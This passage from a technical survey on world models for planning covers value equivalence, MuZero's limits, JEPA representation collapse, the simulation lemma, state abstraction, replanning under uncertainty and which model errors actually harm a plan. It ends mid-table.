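Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer a definition of what such a model has to get right. It uses the *Bellman update*, which is the calculation in value iteration, but for a fixed policy π instead of the best action:

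(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s,a) + γ v(s′) ].

Here v is any function that assigns a number to each state, the policy supplies the action a, and the model supplies the reward and the next state s′. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update in every state, for every policy and function in those sets.

A model can satisfy this definition while being wrong about almost everything. Suppose a push sends the cup to the edge of the table or onto the coaster, each with probability ½, wherever the cup stands. The cup never stops in the middle. The screen then shows one of 1,000 pictures at random. Suppose also that the planner currently assigns a value of 0 to the edge, 5 to the middle and 10 to the coaster, whatever is on the screen.

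| | Where the cup goes | What the screen shows | Update with γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | edge or coaster, ½ each | one of 1,000 pictures | 0.9 × (½ × 0 + ½ × 10) = 4.5 |
| Model | always the middle | always blank | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |

The model is value equivalent for this function and the policy "always push", even though it never predicts the right position or picture. It would still be value equivalent if it were also wrong about every action except pushing.

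This equivalence can fail as the planner learns. If the planner finds that a cup in the middle is worthless, the model's update falls to 0 while the correct one stays at 4.5. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only reduce the number of equivalent models, and that a model equivalent for all policies and all functions must be the true one. In a world with 100 states and four actions, the transition probabilities contain 39,600 free numbers. With four policies, one for each action, at most 20,000 remain free if the model must be equivalent for 50 independent functions, and none if it must be equivalent for 100.

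Whether a detail is irrelevant under this definition therefore depends on what the planner will do with the model. The definition is also looser than the bisimulation condition for merging states, since it accepts the model in the table even though that model is wrong about the cup itself.

Grimm and colleagues also compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to maximize the probability of the observed transitions. They limited the size of the models and tested the resulting policies on small navigation, catching and balancing tasks. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models were very small. Training to predict transitions can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when a small one exists, because it spreads the model's capacity over everything that happens.

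*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that reducing a simplified version of MuZero's training error also reduces a measure of how far the model is from value equivalence. But this holds for the policy that collected the data, and planning is useful mainly for finding other policies.

### MuZero's model on unfamiliar policies

He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned.

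The predictions were very accurate one or two steps ahead, but the error grew with the number of steps, even when the agent followed its own policy and the model predicted no further ahead than it had in training. In any given situation, the model was less accurate for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also made large errors about the better policies the same agents learned later. This limits how much planning can help, because a planner won't choose a better policy if its model gives that policy a low value.

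The researchers then had a planner search with the learned model, without any guidance about which actions to try. They also removed MuZero's separate estimates of long-term value to isolate the model's contribution. The search failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout, and in the pole task it did much worse than the same search with a perfect model.

MuZero normally guides its search with a *policy prior*, a network that suggests actions similar to those the agent has taken before. With this guidance, planning improved on the prior's choices in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though much less than with a perfect model, and did not improve on them in Breakout. In the pole task, He and colleagues checked the search directly and found that the prior steered it towards sequences that the model predicted more accurately.

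These results show that a model trained for value equivalence may not be value equivalent for policies the agent has yet to try. They are consistent with MuZero's success at Go, since the complete program also uses its value estimates and collects new data as its policy changes. He and colleagues suggest that reconstruction might generalise better when data are scarce, because it gives the model more to learn from, but they did not test this.

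### Predicting the representation itself

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, does not need images or rewards as targets. An encoder turns the current and next images into representations, and a predictor computes the next representation from the current one and the action. Training reduces the distance between the prediction and the encoder's output. This distance can shrink either because the predictions improve or because the encoder leaves out what cannot be predicted, so training favors dropping details such as random flicker.

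A world model can work as well without learning to reconstruct its observations. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) replaced Dreamer's reconstruction objective with a JEPA-style predictor and matched Dreamer's performance in the survival game Crafter, where earlier models without reconstruction had done worse.

However, the encoder could reduce the error to zero by giving every image the same representation. Researchers therefore add a penalty that spreads the representations out, for example into a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) shows that this penalty is not enough.

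Suppose the screen now shows a still picture, and the researchers film 1,000 sessions with a different picture in each. The encoder can give each picture its own code and encode nothing about the arm or the cup. The code stays the same throughout a session, so the predictor can copy it with zero error. The codes differ between sessions, so they can have exactly the distribution that minimizes the penalty. Zhang, Terver and colleagues call this *slow-feature collapse*. They prove that, with enough variety in the backgrounds, no penalty that depends only on the overall distribution of representations can rule it out.

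If the arm moved exactly as its motors directed, a representation of its position would have zero prediction error, just as a collapsed representation does. But contact and hidden objects make real footage less predictable, and in the researchers' experiments the model learned to represent the background instead.

| Training objective | Random flicker | Still picture that differs between sessions | Arm | Small cup |
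|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the image | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it | may lose it, as it covers few pixels |
| Predict rewards and values | can drop it | can drop it | keeps what affects the reward | keeps it |
| Predict the representation | drops it | keeps it | may lose it | may lose it |

The table describes what each objective encourages. Real systems often combine objectives, and a small network may not achieve what its objective allows.

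To prevent collapse, Zhang, Terver and colleagues add an *inverse-dynamics* loss, an idea from earlier work. They train another network to infer the arm's action from the representations before and after it, which requires a record of the actions. If the representations contain only the background, they are identical, so the network can only guess and its error stays high.

They tested it on DROID, a set of videos of people operating real robot arms in many places. Their score compares a planned path with the human operator's path. A perfect match scores 100%, staying still scores 0%, and anything worse is negative. Without the inverse-dynamics loss, all 15 models they trained ended up making predictions that barely depended on the arm's actions, and plans made with the most strongly spread-out representations scored about −81% at the end of training. With the loss, the score was about 31%.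 No robot carried out these plans, and the test used only 16 clips, so the result is better evidence that collapse matters than that the repaired model is ready for use.

### Predictable, controllable and relevant

The inverse-dynamics loss helps preserve information about what the arm controls, but the coaster doesn't move when the arm does. A model could omit the coaster and still infer every action perfectly, but the planner would lack the information it needs to decide where to push the cup. Zhang, Terver and colleagues note that this happened in an earlier experiment by Vlad Sobal and others, whose model kept the position of a dot that the agent controlled but lost that of a stationary dot. The loss also doesn't penalise a model for keeping useless details.

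StarWM uses inverse dynamics to select which parts of an image its main representation should help reconstruct. It also uses a *contrastive* loss, which favours features that stay similar from one frame to the next but differ from those in other recordings. These can include features of a stationary target, but also those of a video that plays continuously in the background.

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that has to reach a stationary target. When the background consisted of random frames, StarWM kept track of the target and scored 690. When it was a continuous video, the contrastive loss favoured the video and the score fell to 391. Adding reward prediction raised that score to 789. In another task, the agent had to catch a ball that it could move only indirectly. StarWM lost track of the ball with either background, and using reward prediction to help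 select what the model represented raised its scores from about 100 to about 300.

They think the problem is that a model cannot learn from observations alone whether something predictable but uncontrollable matters. The coaster and the picture on the screen both stay still, and one is relevant only because of the task.

A model that drops details it cannot predict can still plan well if those details are irrelevant. H-JEPA has several levels, and each higher level predicts further ahead in its own representation. In one task, a four-legged robot had to find its way through a simulated maze. The higher levels dropped the positions of its legs, which change quickly, but kept its location. Planning succeeded 73% of the time with three levels and 18% with one.

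Part of this gain came from planning over several timescales. But a three-level version that used the same representation at every level succeeded only a little over half as often as H-JEPA, so leaving out the legs apparently helped too. In two tasks involving moving objects, the parts of the scene changed at more similar speeds, and the higher levels discarded little.

### Keeping the right details with the wrong weights

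A representation can contain everything the task needs and still lead to a bad plan. JEPA planners often choose the actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal, so they need distances in the representation to rank outcomes correctly. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (Kang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows how the penalty against collapse can distort these distances.

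The penalty pushes the representation to vary equally in every direction, so it stretches features that varied little in the training data and squeezes those that varied a lot. In a simplified mathematical setting with very little noise, the planner ends up dividing each feature's squared error by that feature's variance in the training data.

Suppose the cup's position typically varied by 10 cm from side to side and 1 cm from front to back. A plan that leaves the cup 5 cm to the side of the coaster would have a scaled squared error of (5/10)² = 0.25, while one that leaves it 2 cm in front would have an error of (2/1)² = 4. The planner would choose the first plan because its error is lower, even though it leaves the cup more than twice as far from the coaster.

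The distortion matters only when no plan reaches the goal exactly and the planner has to choose between imperfect results. A plan that does reach the goal has zero distance from it under any weights. In a small experiment with a neural encoder, Kang and colleagues reduced the noise in the world by a factor of 30. The model's predictions improved substantially, but the planner's loss hardly changed.

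Their remedy is to learn during training how much the representation should vary in each direction, while keeping the total variation fixed. In four simulated control tasks, this gave a higher success rate than LeWorldModel, the single-level model that H-JEPA extends. Allowing more unequal variation did not always improve the success rate further.

### What a general agent has to know

The methods that drop the most detail work best when someone has specified the task. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals cannot leave out much detail.

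The setting is a world with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the cup, then push it, then return to the start", or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent's policy is deterministic, and for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least 1−δ times the best possible chance.

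Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out the transition probabilities. For example, to find how often a push moves the cup onto the coaster, we ask the agent to attempt the push 100 times, returning the cup to the same place before each attempt. The agent starts by moving left or right, and it achieves the goal if at most k pushes succeed after a left move, or if more than k succeed after a right move. A competent agent picks the more likely option. If we repeat the request with increasing values of k and the agent switches from right to left at about k = 70, the probability is about 0.7.

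Richens and colleagues prove that an estimate of this kind differs from the true probability P by at most

√[ 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ].

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.22 for goals of depth 11, 0.07 for depth 101 and 0.02 for depth 1,001. Halving the bound requires goals about four times as deep. An agent that maintains just a tenth of the best possible success rate up to depth 1,001 must still have the probability right to within about 0.065.

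The bound is much weaker for rare events. If P = 0.001, with depth 1,001 and δ = 0.1, the possible error is about 0.0015, which is larger than P, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract a useful model from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one.

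*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that see only part of the state, provided δ is below ½. It also shows that a deterministic agent in a fully observed world only needs to be competent at choosing between two sequences, a far smaller set of goals. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n.

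As Cifuentes points out, the extension to partly hidden worlds depends on goals that refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the underlying world. The proof also relies on goals without deadlines, for which an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random after its first choice.

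These results don't rule out value-equivalent models and other selective models for general agents, because what an agent must model depends on the environment we choose. The theorem covers goals about every state and action in that environment. If the environment includes the screen, one goal is to wait for a particular picture to appear twice, and an agent whose model leaves out the screen will fail at it. A robot that only moves cups never receives such a goal. If the screen affects neither the arm nor the cup, we can define a smaller environment without it and apply the theorem there. A robot competent at every goal in that smaller environment needs an accurate model of arms and cups, but it can ignore the screen.

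An accurate model can be small, because a few rules can describe a huge number of states, as in the building of 100 rooms. The theorem is about information that an observer can recover from the agent's choices, so it doesn't show that the agent plans by simulating the world. Real environments may also violate the theorem's assumptions. For example, a robot that breaks the cup can't return to a state in which the cup is whole.

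The range of future goals therefore matters more than whether an agent counts as "general". Grimm and colleagues' result supports this, because new tasks require new policies and functions, and each addition can rule out models that were good enough before. A MuZero-style model may be ideal for a robot that will only push cups onto coasters. If the owner later asks the robot to switch off the screen, it will probably have to learn about the screen from new data, whereas a model trained on reconstruction may already represent the screen.

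## Approximations that cost little accuracy, and when they exist

A model can leave out the screen and still be right about the cup, but an approximation makes the model wrong about something that affects the plan. For example, the 80-state model of the robot's building treats seven doors as permanently open, so a robot that plans with it will sometimes arrive at a closed door.

Whether this is a problem depends on the value loss, which is how much worse the chosen plan does in the real world than the best plan would. An approximation is favourable if the value loss is small, even if the model doesn't resemble the world. For example, if every journey takes twice as long in the model as in reality, the model gets every travel time wrong but still ranks the routes correctly, so the value loss is zero for a robot that only has to arrive as soon as possible.

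Suppose the robot can reach the lab in 10 steps through one of the seven doors, or in 14 steps along a corridor. On one day in 20 the door is closed, and the robot has to turn back and take the corridor, for a total of 20 steps. Heading for the door takes 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.5 steps on average, which is still fewer than 14, so the value loss is zero. It stays at zero until the door is closed on 40% of days, when both plans take 14 steps on average.

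Now suppose the robot gets stuck at a closed door and needs 200 steps in total to free itself and reach the lab. Heading for the door takes 19.5 steps on average, so the same error in the model adds an average of 5.5 steps to each trip. Treating the door as open is now harmless only if it is closed on fewer than about 2% of days.

### The simulation lemma

The standard general result about slightly wrong models is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It limits how far a policy's value in the model can be from its value in the world.

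Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no state is worth more than 1/(1−γ). Suppose also that the model has the rewards right, but its probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ in *total variation*, the share of probability it assigns to the wrong states. If the robot's move succeeds 90% of the time and the model predicts 91%, the total variation is 0.01.

1. Let E be the largest error in the value of any state.
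2. A state's value is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The rewards are right, so any error comes from the average.
3. The model assigns up to δ of the probability to the wrong next states. The values of two states differ by at most 1/(1−γ), so this changes the average by at most δ/(1−γ).
4. The model also has the wrong values for the next states, which changes the average by at most E.
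5. Therefore E ≤ γ[δ/(1−γ) + E], and solving for E gives

E ≤ γδ/(1−γ)².

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), appears twice because errors build up over time, as in the bound for influence-based abstraction. With γ = 0.999 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 9,990, although no policy can have a value above 1,000.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to step 3, which counts a further δ of misplaced probability at every step until the total exceeds 100%. They instead track how much of the probability is still in the same place in the model and the world. This overlap is at least 1−δ after one step and (1−δ)ᵗ after t steps. The expected reward at step t can therefore differ by at most 1−(1−δ)ᵗ, and adding up the discounted differences gives

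E ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)).

| γ | Highest possible value | Original bound, δ = 0.01 | Lobel and Parr's bound, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, so no better bound is possible without further assumptions. In a simple example, a robot on a ledge earns 1 per step until it falls off and nothing afterwards. The robot never falls in the world, but the model gives it a 0.01 probability of falling at each step. With γ = 0.99, staying on the ledge is worth 100 in the world and about 50 in the model.

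The figure of one half arises because discounting by 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% risk at each step that the process ends, and the model adds another 1% risk of falling, which roughly halves the expected time on the ledge. In general, the bound reaches half of the highest possible value when δ is about 1−γ. A planner with an effective horizon of 100 steps therefore needs transition errors well below 1 in 100 to get a useful guarantee.

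Errors in the rewards are less serious. If every reward is off by at most 0.01 and the transitions are exact, then for any γ the value is off by at most 1% of the highest possible value.

As with the locality bound, the value loss can be twice the error in a single policy's value. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss can be as much as 99.5 out of a possible 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

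### Why real losses are often smaller

The ledge is an extreme case because the model confuses the best state with the worst. A more typical error puts the robot one room away from where it will really be, which might add a step or two to its route. If the next states that the model confuses differ in value by at most D, step 3 gives an error of δD, and the bound becomes γδD/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and D = 1, the bound is 0.99 out of 100 instead of 50.

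An error in the values also does no harm unless it changes a decision. Suppose turning left is worth 8 to a robot and turning right is worth 6. If the model's estimates are off by less than 1, its estimate for left is above 7 and its estimate for right is below 7, so the robot still turns left. The choice stays the same as long as every error is less than half the gap between the best action and the second-best. If this holds in every state the agent reaches, the agent loses no value.

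Suwandi (2026) points out in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that even a tiny error can reverse the choice between two nearly tied actions. But the agent loses little value by choosing the wrong one. If each action's estimated value is off by at most e, the chosen action is worth at most 2e less than the best one. If the agent faces near-ties at every step, these losses can add up, but to at most 2e/(1−γ).

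The simulation lemma also requires the model to be accurate in every state, even though a plan visits only some of them. Suwandi's own bound for learned models instead limits the error in a plan's value to the chance that the plan reaches situations poorly covered by the training data, plus a term that shrinks as the average training error falls. A robot that keeps to familiar corridors can therefore rely on a model that predicts badly elsewhere.

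### Merging states that are nearly alike

Abel and colleagues relax the exact abstractions described earlier. In their main version, two states can merge if the value of every action, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards, differs between them by at most ε. The merged state's rewards and transition probabilities are weighted averages of those of its members. The value loss is then at most

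2ε/(1−γ)².

The proof resembles the arguments above. The merged model can introduce an error of up to ε at each step, so its action values are off by at most ε/(1−γ). The planner's choice can therefore be worse than the best action by up to 2ε/(1−γ). The agent can make such a mistake at every step, which multiplies the maximum loss by another factor of 1/(1−γ).

In the experiments by Abel and colleagues, γ was 0.95, so no policy could have a value above 20. The bound on the loss is 16 at ε = 0.02 and 20 at ε = 0.025, and any policy would satisfy a bound of 20. Yet in a version of the taxi problem, merging states with ε between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced their number without any loss of value.

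Beyond 0.025, the taxi began to lose value. Abel and colleagues observe that performance in tasks with a goal can collapse suddenly, because an agent that loses a detail it needs to reach the goal receives no reward. Value fell more gradually in a randomly generated problem with 100 states and many near-optimal policies. No two of these states had identical action values, so exact merging could not remove any, but approximate merging removed more and more of them as value fell.

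These results show how much merging is possible, but they don't show that merging saves computation, because the researchers solved each full problem first and used the solution to decide which states to merge. A planner could avoid that step by comparing the states' rewards and transition probabilities, which are available from the start. Abel and colleagues prove a bound for this method, but it grows with the number of states and with the cube of the effective horizon. For 100 states and γ = 0.95, it guarantees nothing unless ε is below about 0.000013.

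Dearden and Boutilier get a much better guarantee when they drop variables with little effect on the reward. Their method approximates only the rewards and keeps the transition probabilities among the merged states exact. If the rewards within each merged state differ by at most Δ, the value loss is at most γΔ/(1−γ), which grows only linearly with the effective horizon 1/(1−γ).

They tested this on a coffee-delivery problem with 2,048 states, whose optimal values ranged from 22.4 to 42.0. Solving the full problem took 1,588 seconds on 1990s computers.

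| States in the smaller model | Time (seconds) | Average value loss | Largest value loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 9.7 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 3.27 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| 32 | 0.3 | 8.26 | 19.6 | 20.9 |

The 256-state model is a clear success, with an average loss of about 1% of the range of values in less than 1% of the computing time. The worst losses came close to the bound in all three models, so a worst-case bound is not always as loose as it was for the taxi.

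A loss that is small in absolute terms can still be all the reward the agent could have earned. In a simpler version of the problem, the robot earns 0.8 per step once its user has coffee and 0.2 per step for staying dry. The small model leaves out the rain and the umbrella, so the robot goes out without an umbrella. It loses little by this if it returns with the coffee. But Dearden and Boutilier point out that if getting coffee turns out to be impossible, staying dry was the best the robot could have done.

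### Longer time steps

A model can also predict less often. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model in which one step covers five of the agent's actions, so the planner needs 20 predictions instead of 100 to look 100 actions ahead.

The simulation lemma shows when this also improves accuracy. With γ = 0.99 per action, the discount over five actions is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. Suppose each long prediction is off by 0.01 in total variation, the same as a short one. The bound on the value error then falls from about 50% to 16% of the highest possible value. If the long prediction instead accumulates the error of five short ones, about 0.049, the bound is still about 49%.

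Longer steps therefore help accuracy only if the more distant state is nearly as easy to predict as the next one. This is plausible for a robot crossing an empty corridor, since it will almost certainly be at the far end in a minute however its wheels slip, but less plausible in a crowd. Longer steps also commit the agent to several actions at once, so it cannot react if someone walks in front of it during a step. And because influences can travel farther during a longer step, the planner has to include more of the surroundings in each prediction.

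### Planning for the likeliest outcome

Planning takes a lot of computation when outcomes are random, because every action can lead to several states and the planner has to work out what to do next from each one. A planner can avoid this by treating the world as deterministic. It assumes that each action has only one outcome, such as the most likely one, and makes a new plan whenever something else happens.

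The planner FF-Replan, for example, passes a deterministic version of the problem to an existing planner called FF, follows FF's plan until an action has an unexpected effect, and then calls FF again. This simple approach won the first international probabilistic planning competition, in 2004. It was not an official entry in 2006, but it did better on that year's problems than the planners that were. Exact methods typically ran out of memory on large competition problems because they store a value for every state.

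Replanning can work this well if the agent can try again after a failure. Suppose each of the robot's moves succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it was. A move then takes 1/0.9, or about 1.1, attempts on average, so a planner that assumes every move will succeed underestimates how many attempts each route takes. But it underestimates every route by the same proportion, so it still picks the shortest one and the value loss is zero.

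FF-Replan's success led some researchers to suggest that replanning might be enough for probabilistic planning in general. Little and Thiebaux responded in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (2007) by defining a class of "probabilistically interesting" problems, on which replanning can do badly.

Suppose a car can reach a town by a short road in three stages or by a long road in five, with a 20% chance of a puncture on each stage. The long road has a garage at every stop and an emergency service in between, while a puncture on the short road leaves the car stranded. The planner assumes the most likely outcome of each stage, which is no puncture, so it takes the short road and arrives with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. On the long road it would always arrive. Replanning after a puncture on the short road would not help, because the car can no longer reach a garage.

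Some planners convert each possible outcome into a separate action, so that no outcome is missing from the model. But this lets the planner choose which outcome occurs. It can select "drive without a puncture" three times in a row, so it still takes the short road.

Pryor and Collins described the trade-off in *Planning for Contingencies* in the 1990s. Treating the world as predictable can work well if the agent has little uncertainty or can recover easily from failure. Otherwise, the agent can lose options it needed to secure in advance. For example, someone who trusts a forecast of sunshine and leaves their umbrella at home can't use it when the rain starts.

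Pryor and Collins's program, Cassandra, prepared for problems with plans such as "try Western Avenue, but if it is blocked, use Ashland". It planned for every known outcome that could affect its goal, however unlikely, because it did not use probabilities. Pryor and Collins reported that it was too slow for practical use.

### Planning for the average outcome

Learned world models often replace random outcomes with their average. If a quantity is 0 half the time and 10 half the time, the single prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 5, even though 5 never occurs. A network trained to reduce squared error therefore tends to predict the mean of the possible next states.

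Chowdhury and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that can reach its goal by crossing a patch of ice in 10 steps or by going round it in 20. The ice breaks half the time, and the agent is then stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Crossing takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, so the agent should go round. But the model predicts a state halfway between crossing and falling, which doesn't look like a fall, so a planner that relies on this prediction may cross.

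Their *mean trap* theorem, from November 2026, shows that better search cannot solve this problem. The argument compares two worlds. In one, the ice breaks half the time, as above. In the other, stepping onto the ice always leads to a state midway between "safe" and "fallen", from which the agent completes the crossing in 10 steps. The average next state is the same in both worlds, so a planner that uses only averages must choose to cross with the same probability, q, in both.

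- If the ice is dangerous, crossing takes 10 steps more than the detour on average, so the planner loses 10q steps.
- If the ice is safe, the detour takes 10 steps more than crossing, so the planner loses 10(1−q) steps.

The two losses add up to 10 whatever the planner does. In general, Chowdhury and colleagues construct a pair of worlds in which the losses add up to at least p(L−T)/2, rounded down, where p is the chance of falling, L is the number of steps in the episode and T is the number of steps crossing takes. This holds however much the planner searches or replans, and however it scores plans.

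The theorem does not prove that every such planner will fall through the ice, because one that always takes the detour never falls, though it wastes time wherever the ice is safe. The safe world is also rather contrived, because its midway state must exactly match the average of the two outcomes.

However, Chowdhury and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they trained LeWorldModel on tasks with random hazards. When the model made a single prediction from a moment just before an agent fell, a simple classifier tended to label that prediction "not fallen".

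Their planner, CoLaP, keeps this world model but adds a second network that generates several possible futures for each plan. CoLaP averages the time to reach the goal across these futures, counting an irreversible failure, such as a fall, as the loss of the whole episode. Averaging the states first could hide a fall that happens in only some of the futures.

In a task with breaking ice, a planner that used a single predicted future succeeded 77.5% of the time, while CoLaP, which used eight, succeeded 99.5% of the time. Across four navigation and reaching tasks with irreversible hazards, their average success rates were 67.9% and 91.4%. On three of these tasks and a block-pushing task, giving the single-future planner at least 20 times as many candidate plans raised its average only from 59.6% to 61.8%, while CoLaP reached 81.4%. The small gain is consistent with the theorem, because more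 search cannot recover an outcome that the averaging has removed.

How the planner scored the futures mattered as much as having several of them. A fallen agent may lie close to the goal, so a score based on distance can favour the plan that led to the fall. A learned estimate of travel time also fails if it has to be the same in both directions. Falling takes one step, so the estimate for getting back out is also one step, although getting out is impossible. With eight futures and no other changes, the success rate on the four navigation and reaching tasks was 61.1% with a symmetric estimate and 88.9% with one that could differ by direction.

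The hazards in these tasks were deliberately severe, and a typical crossing failed half the time. In a control task where random pushes moved the agent but nothing was irreversible, the single-future planner and CoLaP both succeeded every time. Averages can therefore be a very good approximation when the agent can correct for whatever happens. CoLaP also helped little on tasks that the planner could not solve even without the hazard. It almost never succeeded at moving a cube past a hole in a table, because the world model's representation hardly changed when the cube moved.

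Planning for a single outcome also ignores the value of information. Suppose two doors each lead to the goal in 10 steps, but one is locked at random, and trying the locked one adds 8 steps. Guessing takes 14 steps on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked adds 2 steps, for a total of 12. A planner that must commit to one sequence of actions gains nothing from the switch, because it cannot choose a door based on what the switch shows. When Chowdhury and colleagues gave their planner a perfect simulator of this task, letting plans branch on observations raised the success rate from 59% to 87%. The branching planner visited the switch in 73.5% of episodes, and the non-branching planner never did.

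### Simple laws and chaos

None of this explains why good approximations exist. We can easily imagine a world where every detail affects everything else and any simplification ruins every plan.

Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick considered a related puzzle in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016). A greyscale picture with a million pixels and 256 shades has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so no network could store a separate answer for each. Yet networks with a few million parameters classify pictures well. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argue that the pictures come from a physical world whose laws are unusually simple in several ways:

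- **Low degree.** The formula for a physical system's energy, which determines how it moves, is usually a polynomial of degree 2 to 4.
- **Locality.** Things directly affect only what is near them.
- **Symmetry.** The same laws apply in every place, so one set of numbers serves for all of them.
- **Composition.** Complicated structures arise through a sequence of simpler steps, and a network with many layers can copy such a sequence.

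These properties can greatly reduce the number of values needed to specify a function. A table for an arbitrary function of 100 variables with ten possible values each has 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A polynomial of degree 2 in 100 variables has 5,151 coefficients. If the variables are arranged in a row and only neighbours interact, 300 coefficients remain, and if the same rule also applies along the whole row, there are four.

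This is a good explanation of why a short description of the world can be accurate, but it only indirectly supports the existence of favourable approximations. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick explain how small networks can represent useful functions, but not how much value a planner loses by using one. They also assume locality, so their argument is not independent evidence for it. Short descriptions may also be accurate partly because people build level floors, doors that stay where they are and junctions with traffic lights, which make the surroundings easier to predict for robots as well as for people.

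Simple laws do not guarantee easy prediction either. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially, even if the laws are perfectly known. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. A forecast that starts with one-tenth of the error takes log₂10, or about 3.3, doublings to become as bad as the original was at the start. Measuring the weather ten times as accurately therefore keeps the forecast useful for 6.6 more days, and measuring it a million times as accurately keeps it useful for 40 more. If the error instead grew each day by its starting size, measuring ten times as accurately would keep the forecast useful for more than ten times as long.

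Chaos limits predictions of the exact state, but many plans depend only on how often things happen. Pryor and Collins note that someone with perfect knowledge of the forces on a tossed coin could in principle predict how it will land. A gambler without that knowledge can still plan with a model in which heads has a probability of one half. Similarly, a farmer can choose a crop by the average rainfall in July without knowing whether it will rain on the 14th. A couple planning an outdoor wedding for that day does need to know. If they have to fix the date a year ahead, no weather model will help them much, but they can still hire a tent in case it rains.

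## Which model errors harm a plan, and how search finds them

The simulation lemma sums up a model's mistakes in one number, the share of probability the model assigns to the wrong states. Two models with the same number can still lead to very different plans if, for example, one is wrong about the colour of a lamp and the other about whether the robot is carrying the parcel.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured how much this matters in a world small enough to solve exactly. An agent on an 8 × 8 grid, divided into two rooms by a wall, has 60 steps to pick up a key, open the only door in the wall and reach a goal in the other room. The best policy takes 11 to 13 steps.

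Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them are relevant: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six never affect the reward or the relevant numbers. They are a colour that stays fixed, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two objects that move at random.

Wang and colleagues tested 55 models of this world. They made 48 by adding random noise to the true rules, varying the amount on the relevant and irrelevant numbers, and trained the other seven as neural networks. They used the same kind of planner with every model. It simulated every sequence of a few moves, scored the predicted outcomes, took the first move of the best sequence and planned again from the new state.

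They compared two measures of prediction error over up to ten steps. Total error is the average squared error on all twelve numbers, while *decision-relevant prediction error* counts only the six relevant ones. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with planning success, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with better planning.

| Models | Total error | Decision-relevant error |
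|---|---|---|
| All 55 | −0.25 | −0.84 |
| 48 with added noise | −0.32 | −0.98 |
| 7 learned | +0.43 | +0.43 |

In the clearest comparison, two models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. Planning with the model that had noise only on the irrelevant numbers succeeded 97% of the time, as often as with a perfect model. Planning with the other model, which had most of its noise on the relevant numbers, succeeded 37% of the time.

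Part of this is true by construction, since the planner ignores the irrelevant numbers when it scores an outcome. The experiment measured the size of the effect. Total error, which people often use to compare world models, hardly predicted success.

Small errors on the relevant numbers did no harm either. The planner rounds positions to the nearest square, so noise of a tenth of a square per step left the success rate at 97%. The rate fell to 85% with noise of two tenths and to 46% with three tenths.

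### What an average error hides

Relevance depends on the task, so two models can be equally good for one task but not for another. Wang and colleagues compared a model with noise on the fixed colour to one with noise on the flipping bit. In the original task, planning with either model succeeded 97% of the time. In a second task, the colour determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard that ended the episode. Success fell to 82% with the colour-noise model but stayed at 97% with the bit-noise model, even though the bit-noise model had a slightly higher total error.

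A low average error can also hide a mistake about a rare event. One network learned from 12,000 random moves, which seldom included picking up the key. When the agent picked it up, the correct value for "carrying the key" was 1, but the network predicted 0.19. Anything below 0.5 counted as not carrying it, so in the model the door could never open. The agent wandered around the first room and failed every time. Yet the network's average error on the "carrying the key" value was slightly lower than that of a network trained on a better mix of moves.

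The seven learned models in the comparison are the most awkward evidence for decision-relevant error. Five of them are enough to show the problem.

| How the network was trained | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
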